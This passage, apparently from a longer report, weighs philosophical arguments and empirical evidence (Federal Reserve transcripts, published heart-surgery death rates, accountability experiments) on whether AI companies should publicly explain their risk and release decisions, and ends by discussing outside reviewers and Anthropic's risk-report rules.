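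Researchers do have a duty not to mislead people, and the case for discretion is weakest when discretion would mislead them. The DeepMind researcher suggests that audiences should assume company employees aren't saying everything they think, and concedes that some listeners will draw the wrong conclusions. But even listeners who know a speaker is holding back can't tell how much. A researcher who thinks the race is reckless can decline to discuss it, but shouldn't give interviews that suggest they think otherwise.

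Companies could make this choice easier by polling their safety staff anonymously before a release and publishing the results. Readers might learn, for example, that 31 of the 40 people who had read a risk assessment agreed with it and nine thought the risk was higher. No one would have to risk their influence, though colleagues on a very small team might guess who had objected.

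## Could a duty to explain make expert decisions worse?

Several philosophers doubt a premise of the case for publishing reasons, which is that experts would make decisions the same way if they had to explain them publicly. They argue that experts who have to explain themselves may invent reasons, avoid good choices that are hard to defend, or lose trust they deserve. If so, a duty to explain could make AI companies worse at judging danger.

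### Reasons made up for the public

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust, and that openness can increase deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". Head teachers, for example, may write bland references that give an employer no useful information. She also criticises the targets that British governments set for public services, which can give a hospital a reason to concentrate on the procedures that shorten its waiting list fastest, even when other patients need treatment more.

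In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen (2022) reads Onora O'Neill as arguing that experts who must explain themselves publicly will invent reasons. A doctor might act on trained instinct and then write down a reason that fits the official criteria. An AI company could do the same. Suppose five biologists read a model's plans and conclude that it can't replace a rare weapons specialist. They struggle to say why, so the company cites a benchmark score that happens to be below a threshold. Critics then spend months attacking the benchmark, but nothing they find could change the decision because it was never based on the score.

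Letting this company keep its reasons secret would not make it more honest. It cited the score because it expected readers to dismiss expert opinion, so regulators could reduce the temptation to give a false reason by accepting the judgment of five biologists as a reason. Readers can also compare a published reason with the company's later decisions. If the next model scores above the threshold and the company releases it anyway, they can see that the score probably never mattered.

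O'Neill's evidence that openness harms trust is thin. She observes that trust seems to have receded as openness advanced, but she also argues that polls showing a loss of trust are unreliable, since people keep using the hospitals and medicines they claim to mistrust. If trust hasn't fallen, openness can't have reduced it. She also wants experts to account for their work to people with the time and experience to assess it, and she thinks the public needs information it can check. Her argument is much stronger against crude targets and excessive documentation than against a short, honest explanation.

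### Choices that are easy to defend

Nguyen thinks O'Neill underestimates the harm, because openness can change what experts do as well as what they write. He calls this the epistemic intrusion argument:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts have no access to many of the experts' real reasons.
3. Experts therefore feel pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can understand.
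4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Some expert reasoning is fully explicit but takes years of training to assess, such as a statistician's judgement that a study misused its data. Other reasoning never becomes explicit, as when an experienced paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, movement and eye contact. Everyone is a layperson about most things, as a nuclear scientist is about medicine and carpentry, so Nguyen isn't calling the public stupid.

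The damage depends on how closely outsiders can check. Nguyen gives the example of the US National Endowment for the Arts. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it funded sold few tickets. Its officials could have replied that a play was daring or brilliant, but Congress couldn't tell a sincere judgement from favouritism. Ticket sales are public, so officials couldn't exaggerate them. They could choose the best of the plays likely to sell reasonably well, which would exclude some good plays. Or they could choose plays for their sales, and then their knowledge of theatre would hardly matter.

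Nguyen describes real cases of experts who adopted the public measure as their own goal. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long relied on how little they spent on administration. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff they needed. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could look like a failure. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, administrators at first weighed the rankings against their other values. Within a decade, most seemed to treat the rankings as their main goal.

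An AI company could go wrong in the same way, and not only by taking too much risk. Suppose an experienced tester strongly suspects that a model's behavior in tests is misleading but can't point to a failed test. Executives who expect to defend every decision publicly may find it easier to release the model than to explain a costly delay. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring a full explanation only when a company releases a model, and letting it delay on a hunch.

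Whether a duty to explain helps overall depends partly on how many mistakes outsiders catch. In an invented example, experts working in private misjudge 5 models out of every 100, while experts who stick to reasons they can defend in public misjudge 8. Outsiders would have to catch more than 3 of those 8 mistakes in time for the duty to reduce the number that remain. If they caught only 2, 6 would remain, one more than if the experts had worked in private.

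Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, and Nguyen's cases don't help much, because they mostly involve simple scores that outsiders imposed. He chose them as the most intrusive kind of transparency. But Charity Navigator didn't ask charities to explain their decisions when it rated them. A charity that published its reasons could have told donors why it needed more staff.

A closer case comes from the economist Andrea Prat, whose work Alfred Moore discusses in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018). Some investors judge fund managers only by their yearly returns, while pension funds also ask them to explain their strategy. Prat argues that managers who have to explain themselves do worse, because they choose what the client considers sensible over what they think will work. This is a good reason to judge experts by results when results arrive soon enough.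 Moore points out that we can't judge climate scientists this way, because their warnings are meant to prompt action before the damage occurs. The same applies to experts assessing whether an AI model might help cause a pandemic.

Nguyen concedes that corruption and bias thrive in the same unexplained judgements as expertise, and that outsiders can rarely tell them apart. Philosophy departments once hired people largely on a feeling for who was "good at philosophy", which kept the profession dominated by white men, and only plain numbers exposed the problem. He therefore recommends giving experts wide latitude, with occasional inspections instead of constant surveillance. In a shorter summary of the argument, he writes that transparency is worth using when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. Decisions to release a frontier model meet these conditions better than arts funding does,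 because the stakes are high and the companies making the decisions profit from a release.

But Nguyen thinks transparency is particularly justified when experts have to make decisions outside their expertise. For example, developers of a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes have to choose between different ideas of fairness, but their training doesn't make them experts on fairness. By the same reasoning, a virologist at an AI company may know best whether a model's plan would work, but has no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept.

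### Judgement that nobody can put into words

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepts that much good judgement is hard to explain but thinks experts can still tell people something useful about it. He compares experts to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part searches through possible sequences of moves, which a person can follow. The other is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is, and nobody can easily trace its estimates to the huge number of games it was trained on. A Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would play worse.

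Kulveit also warns that people often reach a conclusion by one mental process and produce arguments for it by another, so an expert may abandon a sound conclusion when somebody refutes the argument. In his example, someone doubts that a productivity system would suit a particular person. Asked why, the doubter cites studies mentioned on Twitter, learns that the studies are weak, and gives in. But the doubt came from meeting about a hundred people on training courses. Kulveit would prefer the doubter to admit that they can't explain the judgement, describe that experience, and add that similar feelings had proved right more than half the time.

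This is a good answer to Nguyen, because it lets experts use their intuition without inventing a reason for it. But a track record has to be compared with a baseline. If nine out of ten people abandon the system, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time, so being right "more than half" the time is a poor record.

An AI company could report, for example, that its main biology reviewer predicted whether each of 60 model-written plans would work in a laboratory and was right about 48. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 40. Readers could then give the reviewer's opinion some weight without understanding the plans. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes, so companies would have to use the most similar questions they can check. The results may be embarrassing, as they were for the experts who greatly overestimated how many novices would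 succeed in the laboratory trial, but readers should know about such errors before they rely on similar predictions.

### Reasons that only insiders feel

Nguyen's second argument concerns communities more than technical skill. He calls a reason "intimate" if only members of a group can understand it or feel its full force:

1. Some reasons are available only to members of a particular community.
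2. Outsiders therefore can't grasp many of the members' real reasons for acting.
3. A demand for transparency requires members to justify themselves in terms that outsiders can grasp.
4. This demand distorts what members do and how they justify it.

His main example comes from a university that funded a support programme for LGBTQ+ students and staffed it with members of that community and their allies, whom it hired for their experience. The staff wanted spaces that only LGBTQ+ students could enter, but they had to persuade administrators, most of whom had never lived with anti-LGBTQ+ harassment. The administrators understood the idea but worried more about discrimination against other students.

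A safety team that has worked together for years will have intimate reasons too. Its members may know that one colleague rarely raises an alarm, so everyone should listen when she does. This would be hard to convey in a published report, and even experts at another company might miss it.

But the argument does little to excuse AI companies from explaining their decisions. The support programme was making decisions for its own community, and the administrators had power over it. An AI company has power over outsiders, who have intimate reasons of their own. People who lived through a deadly epidemic may appreciate the seriousness of a 1% chance of another one better than the executives who accept that risk. Nguyen's argument is therefore a reason for companies to listen to such people as well as explain decisions to them.

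### When openness damages deserved trust

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or even honest. He asks only that they avoid "wishful speaking". As Moore reconstructs his argument, people who rely on scientists assume that they should believe claims that meet scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for the claims they endorse to meet those standards.

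Few people who distrust climate science reject its standards. Most doubt that its institutions are working properly, and they judge this by a "folk philosophy of science" that may be badly wrong. They may think, for example, that good scientists always welcome debate or never let values affect their work. When they see how scientists really behave, they can mistake a healthy institution for a corrupt one, so openness can destroy trust that the institution deserved.

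John's main example is the "Climategate" affair. In 2009, shortly before a major climate summit, somebody published emails between prominent climate scientists, many taken from the University of East Anglia. One scientist had written about a "trick" to "hide the decline". In a different email, he promised to keep two papers out of an international report. Moore considers the emails unremarkable on closer inspection, and nothing like evidence of fraud. But according to *Extract from Chapter 50 Climategate* (2013), just over half of the respondents to an American poll six weeks later had followed the story, and 47% of those who had followed it said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening. Some of them may have been sceptical already, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds, so the true effect could be smaller.

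An honest AI company could suffer in the same way. Anthropic disclosed that its biology reviewers disagreed and that it couldn't be fully confident about known weapons. A reader who expects science to produce certainty may trust Anthropic less than a rival that publishes one reassuring sentence. *Lying increases trust in science* describes how openness increases trust when the news is good and reduces it when the news is bad. Rather than recommend lying, it proposes teaching people that science is fallible.

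Moore accepts that the problem is real but rejects John's solution. John would let scientists lead people towards the best-supported beliefs even if this means hiding uncertainty. The method works only while nobody knows about it, and only on people who already trust the speaker. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors would have chosen not to tell patients they had cancer, and those doctors also thought they were acting in their patients' interests.

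He adds that laypeople seldom judge experts alone. They rely on "trust proxies", such as legislators, journalists or campaign groups, who have looked into the matter more closely. British members of parliament, for example, investigated the Climategate emails though they weren't climate scientists. Critics can also improve the science. AIDS activists with no research training challenged how researchers ran clinical trials, and Moore thinks both sides can learn from such exchanges. He also thinks distrust can be useful, because it leads people to create safeguards that make experts more trustworthy.

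The reaction to Climategate also counts against blaming everything on public ignorance. *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce, 2020) reports that the critics included environmentalists, scientists from other fields, the editor of *The Lancet* and the British government's chief scientific adviser. These people knew how science works. The scientists' resistance to outside scrutiny probably caused some of the damage, which earlier openness might have prevented. *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (Impact Ethics, 2026) argues that people lose confidence in official guidance when it changes without explanation. AI companies that keep revising their thresholds risk the same loss of confidence.

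Ben Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, makes better use of John's insight. He agrees that simply letting people look inside an expert institution may confuse them, so he wants experts to interpret what people find there. A doctor who recommends a vaccine might discuss a discredited theory with a patient who fears it, but not raise it with a patient who has never heard of it. Almassi doesn't want doctors to deceive either patient. For an AI company, interpretation would mean telling readers whether disagreement among reviewers is normal and how much it affected the decision.

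John's argument is also weaker when a company uses it, because it depends on people being right to trust the experts, and the public doesn't yet know whether it should trust AI companies. A company can't justify withholding its reasons by assuming that they are good.

### Three kinds of transparency

Some of these disputes continue because people use "transparency" to mean different things. Hanna Metzen's *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. Mere transparency means making information available, whether or not anyone can understand it. Publicity means communicating it so that the intended audience can understand and assess it. Accountability means the audience can also reply, and experts must respond to criticism or face sanctions. Metzen writes about the values and interests behind scientific advice, but the distinctions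 also apply well to AI companies.

| Kind | What an AI company might do | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Mere transparency | Disclose that a reviewer owns shares in the company | Readers can't tell whether the shares mattered, so they may dismiss a sound review. The reviewer may also feel freer to be biased, having warned them |
| Publicity | Explain how it weighed blocking harmless research against missing a dangerous request | The explanation takes time to write and read. Experts may simplify their reasons until they are no longer the real ones |
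| Accountability | Reply to critics and change the decision if they are right | Hostile or powerful critics may intimidate experts, who then understate what they believe |

Metzen presents these dangers as plausible, not inevitable, and thinks experiments are needed to find out how large they are. Her main point is that each argument for openness requires a particular kind of openness. Disclosing the shares may be enough to help people decide whom to trust, but experts need to explain a value judgement to show that it was legitimate, and they need to reply to critics to correct hidden mistakes.

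Fuller disclosure can therefore reduce the distrust that partial disclosure causes. Readers who learn only that a reviewer owns shares in the company have reason to be suspicious and no way to settle the doubt. If the company adds that two reviewers without shares reached the same conclusion, the suspicion should shrink. A company that publishes two hundred pages of test results in specialist language has mostly achieved mere transparency, so it may attract distrust without gaining much from the disclosure.

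### What a company may keep secret

Some information is dangerous to publish even if everyone understands it perfectly. Attackers could use the model's correct answers to a virology test, a working method for getting past its safeguards, or the exact point at which a classifier blocks a request. Even a general statement that the model is most helpful at a particular stage of making a weapon could help them. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test for later models.

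Competitors would want different details, such as training methods, planned release dates and how much faster a company's researchers work with AI. Keeping these details secret mainly protects the company's profits, so it deserves less weight than secrecy that protects the public. But secrecy about training methods can also protect the public, since a careless rival could use a leaked method to build a dangerous model sooner. Rivals could have used the internal measures that Anthropic cut from a public risk report to judge how fast the company was moving, but critics could also have used them as evidence about whether it had crossed its own threshold.

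Confidentiality is easy to misuse because outsiders can't inspect the withheld material. One of the Climategate emails shows how a real restriction can cover for another motive. A scientist told someone who had asked for data that he was not supposed to pass some of it on, but added that he would refuse even if the World Meteorological Organization agreed, because "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". A company could likewise withhold a result that is only embarrassing by claiming it is hazardous.

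Even an honest company's redactions will tend to make its models look safer than they are. Publishing a test in which a model failed to help an attacker is usually harmless, but publishing a detailed account of a success may not be. A company that withholds only dangerous results will therefore publish most of the failures and few of the successes. It could correct for this by stating, for example, that it withheld nine results and that seven of them raised its estimate of the risk.

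A test from the philosopher Annette Baier, which Almassi applies to medicine, helps separate good secrets from bad ones. Baier considers trust morally corrupt if it depends on something that would destroy the trust if the trusting person discovered it. A surprise party passes this test because the guest of honour won't end the friendship on learning of the plan. Most people would also approve if a company openly said it was hiding a virology answer from attackers, but the company couldn't admit to hiding its reviewers' objections to protect sales without losing their trust.

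Many secrets also need to be kept only for a limited time. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra had attacked because the flaws might still be open, but that reason no longer applies once the manufacturers have fixed them. A company could set a date for each omission, when it will either publish the material or explain why it still can't.

### What laypeople would need to judge

Of these objections, only John's could count against every public explanation, since even a short and careful one may reveal doubt or disagreement that readers misunderstand. This risk of misunderstanding is a reason to explain what the disagreement means. It would justify silence only if people already had good grounds to trust the company and there were no better way to keep that trust. Confidentiality can rule out particular details, and occasionally it can delay a whole explanation, such as when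 revealing a danger would show attackers where to look. It rarely prevents a company from publishing how much risk it accepted or who made the decision.

Nguyen's and Kulveit's arguments count mainly against requiring experts to make every technical step clear to laypeople. Most laypeople can't tell whether a plan for growing a virus would work. If a company relied only on evidence that laypeople could assess, it would have to ignore its best reviewers. But people don't need to know virology to ask why the company accepted a 3% chance of serious harm instead of 1%, or why it didn't wait three months for a better test.

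Technical work and value judgements overlap, as they did when pathologists had to decide how to count borderline tumours in rats. A company could explain the few such choices that would have reversed its conclusion if made differently, and needn't explain the hundreds of smaller ones. For example, it could explain why it counted a model's refusals as wrong answers if counting them as right would have put the model over the threshold.

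## What happened when other experts were made to explain themselves?

Nguyen's argument is partly a prediction that public scrutiny pushes experts towards choices they can easily defend. Researchers have tested similar predictions on central bankers, heart surgeons and laboratory volunteers, though not on AI companies. The volunteers had to give reasons, as experts would in a public explanation. The surgeons instead had their results published, and the central bankers their private discussions, so those two cases test the effect of public explanation only indirectly.

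### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks, sets interest rates in the United States. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members thought no full record survived, because staff later recorded over the tapes. But staff had also kept a nearly complete typed copy of each discussion. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that these transcripts existed in October 1993, under pressure from Congress. He had warned that publication would reduce the debate to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

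Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they believed nobody would read it with what they said once they knew people would. The comparison tests the effect of publishing the full record of deliberation, which is much more than most people mean by an explanation.

Meade and Stasavage made the first such comparison in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. After 1993 members were less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal, even when the researchers allowed for the state of the economy. The Fed had always published the votes, so the new policy should not have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage report that it didn't.

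The raw counts are harder to interpret. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses the same data but leaves out 1993. Voting members voiced dissent 48 times out of 325 (15%) in the four years before the change and 27 times out of 320 (8%) in the four years after. Formal votes against Greenspan fell more steeply, from 35 to 13. Those votes were already public, so publishing transcripts can't directly explain why they fell, and members may simply have agreed more in the later period.

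Swank and colleagues offer another explanation, that the real debate moved out of the recorded meeting. Members who want to look competent have a reason to settle their differences beforehand and then present a united front. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that the governors' private meeting the day before was a truer exchange of ideas than the official one. Governors' voiced dissents fell from 17 to 5, while those of the regional presidents, who didn't attend the private meetings, fell only somewhat. This fits the theory, but Meyer joined after 1993, so his memoir can't show that the private debates began because of the transcripts.

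Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that publication did much harm. They point out that disagreement with Greenspan was already low and that new members were more moderate. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for language associated with reasoning. It appeared in 14.3% of sentences before the change and 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they controlled for who was chairman and for economic conditions, publication had no significant effect. However, their method counts how often members argued, so a prepared argument read aloud would score as well as one that changed a colleague's mind.

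### Separating preparation from conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, expected publication to have two opposite effects. Members who care about their reputations would prepare better, because outsiders would eventually see how well informed they were. They would also be more reluctant to stand out, because a lone dissenter who is wrong looks foolish.

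A simple comparison of the years before and after shows that members later asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate statements in policy discussions, but spoke at greater length and used 45% more numbers. This looks like people reading from scripts, but it could also have other causes, since the economy changed, economists' debates became more technical, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly.

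To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about newcomers, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from the record, whereas a recession affects everyone's conversation. Suppose, with invented figures, that newcomers went from using 6 numbers per discussion to 12, while veterans went from 8 to 10. The researchers would attribute 2 of the newcomers' 6 extra numbers to the general trend, because veterans also added 2, and the other 4 to concern about reputation.

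They then used the structure of the meetings to distinguish preparation from conformity. In the first main discussion, members presented their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he said which policy he wanted and everyone had to respond. Better preparation should therefore show up mainly in the first discussion and conformity in the second.

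Both effects appeared where the theory predicted. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, newcomers used more numbers, talked more about data and raised a wider range of topics in the first discussion. In the second discussion, their questions fell relative to those colleagues by the equivalent of 52% of the earlier average, and their statements by 34%. They also kept closer to the topics their colleagues discussed and were slightly less likely to challenge Greenspan.

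Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring influence, meaning how well the topics one member raised predicted what others discussed later. Newcomers had more influence on other members after 1993, including on Greenspan. They conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The researchers also ran their test on a false date, October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened. For newcomers' use of numbers in the first discussion, the false date produced an effect of 47.5%, almost the same as the 48.1% for the real date. The false result was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and most of the other measures didn't show a similar match, but the 48.1% figure is weak evidence. The test would also count a newcomer as influential for raising a bad idea that everyone then had to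 discuss, and the researchers accept that their results don't show that monetary policy improved.

### Whether the decisions improved

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines whether it did. It uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate a mathematical model of the committee. In the model, the economy needs either tighter or looser policy. Members have imperfect information about which it needs, lean towards one or the other, and want to look like experts.

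They too found less disagreement after 1993, but they estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy on average. This was mainly because members who habitually favoured high or low rates moderated their bias to look competent. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms.

Nobody has an independent list of the correct interest rates, so "right" here means right according to the model. The result still shows why counting dissents can't settle the question. If a company's safety staff object less often once they know their objections will be published, they may have become afraid to speak, or they may have dropped objections they couldn't support.

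The Bank of England has tried to get its committee members to prepare without making them conform. They debate freely on the first day of a meeting and mostly read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank decided to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Hansen and colleagues think this is sensible because members have already done their thinking by the second day.

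The Fed is still arguing about how much to disclose. In June 2026, its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, cut back its post-meeting statements and removed their hints about future interest rates, which may make markets more volatile, according to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026). But in October, a former official at the Fed's Richmond bank called for the Fed to release transcripts and staff forecasts earlier, according to *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026).

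### Heart surgeons and their death rates

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. This tested the effect of publishing scores, but not of requiring explanations, because surgeons didn't have to say why they had operated on one patient and refused another.

A surgeon can lower their published death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 10 who each have a 20% risk. If the surgeon operates on all 100, an average of 2.9 will die. If the surgeon refuses the 10 sickest, the published death rate falls from 2.9% to 1%. But if each of those 10 has a 30% chance of dying without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 3.9. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which reduces this incentive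 but doesn't remove it, because a surgeon can notice signs of danger that the formula leaves out.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with states that published no reports. They also followed all heart attack patients, including those who had no surgery, because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was in that group. After publication began, patients given bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, relative to heart attack patients as a group. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and health got worse, particularly among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

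Doctors' own accounts support the finding about selection. In *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania, and 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

Later studies are more favourable. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, followed New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals that the state had identified as poor performers lost some of their healthier patients to competitors, and their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were, later fell. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, studied why surgeons in Pennsylvania improved. Learning that they had done worse than they thought compared with their colleagues had about four times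 as much effect as the prospect of losing patients.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dranove and colleagues measured what happened in the first few years to everyone who might have needed surgery, including people whom surgeons turned away. The later studies mostly measured how well hospitals and surgeons treated the patients they accepted, over a longer period. Surgeons could have become more skilful while some very sick people lost access to them. The first approach is better for judging the policy as a whole because it includes the people who were turned away, who couldn't benefit from better surgery.

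### When having to justify a judgement helps

Experiments on accountability come closer to testing a duty to give reasons. In a typical experiment, volunteers make a judgement, and some know they will have to justify it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce bias, do nothing or make it worse, depending on how it is set up. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and judges how people reached the decision rather than its outcome.

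It matters when people learn that they must explain a decision, because they defend what they have already decided. In Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), volunteers read evidence about a murder case. Most gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those told beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those told after reading the evidence did not.

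People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards it. Similarly, the Fed's newcomers prepared more for the discussion in which Greenspan had not yet taken a position, and conformed more in the one he opened with a proposal. An AI company could therefore have its reviewers write down their judgements of a model before any executive says whether the company hopes to release it.

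Judging people on outcomes can make them cling to a bad decision. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, asked students to put more money into a product that was doing badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided were less likely to keep backing their earlier choice than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. This may help explain the surgeons' behaviour, since death rates are a way of judging people on outcomes.

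Even well-timed accountability can distort judgment. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had volunteers predict students' grades from a few useful facts mixed with irrelevant details. Volunteers who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to the irrelevant details, presumably because they were trying to take everything into account. A company that has to explain a release might similarly give weight to a saturated benchmark just because it has the score.

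Most of these experiments used students, who had little at stake and no colleagues to protect. The judgements took minutes, whereas a release decision takes weeks and involves many people. The results are useful for designing a duty to explain, but not for predicting how much it would improve decisions.

### Whether reasons and doubts affect trust

Companies and governments often hope that an explanation will make a decision easier to accept, and researchers have tested that too.

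De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, gave people different descriptions of how representatives in a school had made a decision. Openness could make the decision seem more legitimate, but a careful justification after a private discussion usually worked as well as an open discussion. An open discussion did better only when it came close to an ideal of reasoned debate, which few real meetings do.

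In other experiments, reported in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht found that openness was less likely to help with decisions that trade human life and well-being against other things, such as those in health care, than with decisions about culture and leisure. People may dislike being reminded that someone makes these trade-offs. AI companies that explain how much pandemic risk they accept should expect the same reaction.

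De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, draw on this research to argue that public bodies that use AI should justify their decisions without disclosing the entire process. They report no new experiment, and their aim is for people to see the decisions as legitimate. A persuasive but false reason can also make a decision seem legitimate, so people's acceptance of a justified decision is not evidence that the decision was good.

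Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce public trust less than many experts fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration, and others read the same figure with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the warning was verbal.

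This is some evidence against Stephen John's worry that honesty about doubt destroys deserved trust. It is also a reason for companies to publish ranges instead of phrases like "hard to be fully confident". But a range around an immigration figure expresses only mild doubt, and the experiments didn't test how people react when a company admits that its experts disagree about whether a product could help cause a catastrophe.

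### Scores, reasons and deliberations

Publishing scores, reasons and deliberations had different effects, partly because each gives experts a different way to make themselves look better.

| What becomes public | Closest evidence | Main benefit | Main danger | How an AI company might respond badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Death rates for heart surgery | Poor performers improved | Surgeons avoided the sickest patients | Run tests that the model is likely to pass |
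| Reasons | Laboratory experiments | More careful thinking, and decisions that people accept more readily | People defend what they have already decided, or give weight to irrelevant facts | Write the justification after choosing to release |
| Deliberations | The Fed's transcripts | Newer members prepared more | Fewer questions and less open disagreement | Settle disputes in private before the official meeting |

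The table suggests that companies should publish their reasons soon after a decision, and should publish scores only from tests chosen in advance or by someone else. They should be more careful about publishing deliberations. A company could let its staff argue in private and then have each senior reviewer publish a short statement of their position, much as the Bank of England does with the second day of its meetings. This would show where reviewers disagreed without exposing every half-formed idea.

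A duty to explain would mainly require experts to publish their reasons, and the evidence is weakest for that kind of disclosure. Scores and deliberations have been public for decades in fields where experts had a lot to lose, but most of the evidence on publishing reasons comes from volunteers and hypothetical decisions. The Fed's case helps somewhat, because its members prepared reasons that they knew outsiders would eventually read. But it can't show what would have happened if they had published only those reasons and kept the debate secret.

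### What carries over to companies that profit from the decision

Some of this evidence is still relevant despite commercial interests. Hospitals also lose money when they get a bad score, and publication still led some of them to improve. Kolstad's result is particularly encouraging because it suggests that professionals respond to learning they did badly even when they lose no business. Safety researchers might react the same way if they learned that their predictions were worse than those of researchers at another company. Their employer might not, because embarrassment improves a company's work only if the people who run it care about the same things as the researchers.

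Outsiders also had much more control over the record in the older cases. State governments calculated the surgeons' death rates, and the Fed's staff had transcribed the meetings before anyone expected to publish them. An AI company usually chooses its own tests, writes its own account of them and decides what to leave out. The surgeons avoided difficult patients even though the state adjusted the death rates for how sick the patients were. A company that designs its own test can get a good result more easily than the surgeons could.

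Private meetings would probably also be a bigger problem at AI companies than at the Fed. The Fed tries to follow the spirit of a federal open-government law, which discourages the whole committee from meeting informally beforehand. Companies have no such tradition, and their lawyers may advise staff not to write down objections that could later appear in a lawsuit. If a company were forced to publish its internal discussions, the record could therefore contain little disagreement because people had already made the decisions by phone.

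The Fed's members mostly gained from looking competent and unbiased, which explains the improvement that Iaryczower and colleagues estimate. Employees at an AI company, especially those who own shares, may gain more from pleasing executives who want to release a model. Publication would work better for experts who could build a reputation outside the company by being right, for example because other employers and governments could read their signed statements.

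AI companies could also publish their discussions after a delay, and it could be shorter than the five-year one. AI models become obsolete in much less than five years, so a company that waited two or three years would give away few useful secrets. The transcripts would come too late to stop a model's release, but they could show whether the reasons the company gave at the time were the real ones. That would only work if the company had published its reasons when it made the decision.

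## Can outside reviewers stand in for the public?

Transcripts released after two or three years don't help someone who wants to know now whether a company's judgement of risk is sound. Some of the evidence also has to stay private. Since 2025 Anthropic has been trying a compromise. It writes out its full reasoning for outside experts to read, and the public gets a redacted version along with the experts' verdict. Shareholders rely on something similar when an auditor inspects a firm's books and publishes an opinion on its accounts.

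Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the reason for using outside reviewers. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The public benefits from outside review only if the experts see the important evidence and are free to publish unfavorable findings.

### Anthropic's rules for risk reports

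In each risk report, Anthropic must describe how it chose its threat models, what it found in testing, and which safeguards it had in place. It must then explain its reasoning about the remaining risk, including whether and why the benefits justify it. It must also disclose any noteworthy lapses in the safeguards it described in the previous report.

Anthropic could cut passages for reasons beyond the legal, commercial, safety and privacy grounds it lists. It promises to disclose every cut and to try to give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general. A reader might learn only that Anthropic removed two paragraphs to protect trade secrets.

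| Reader | What they receive | What they can do |
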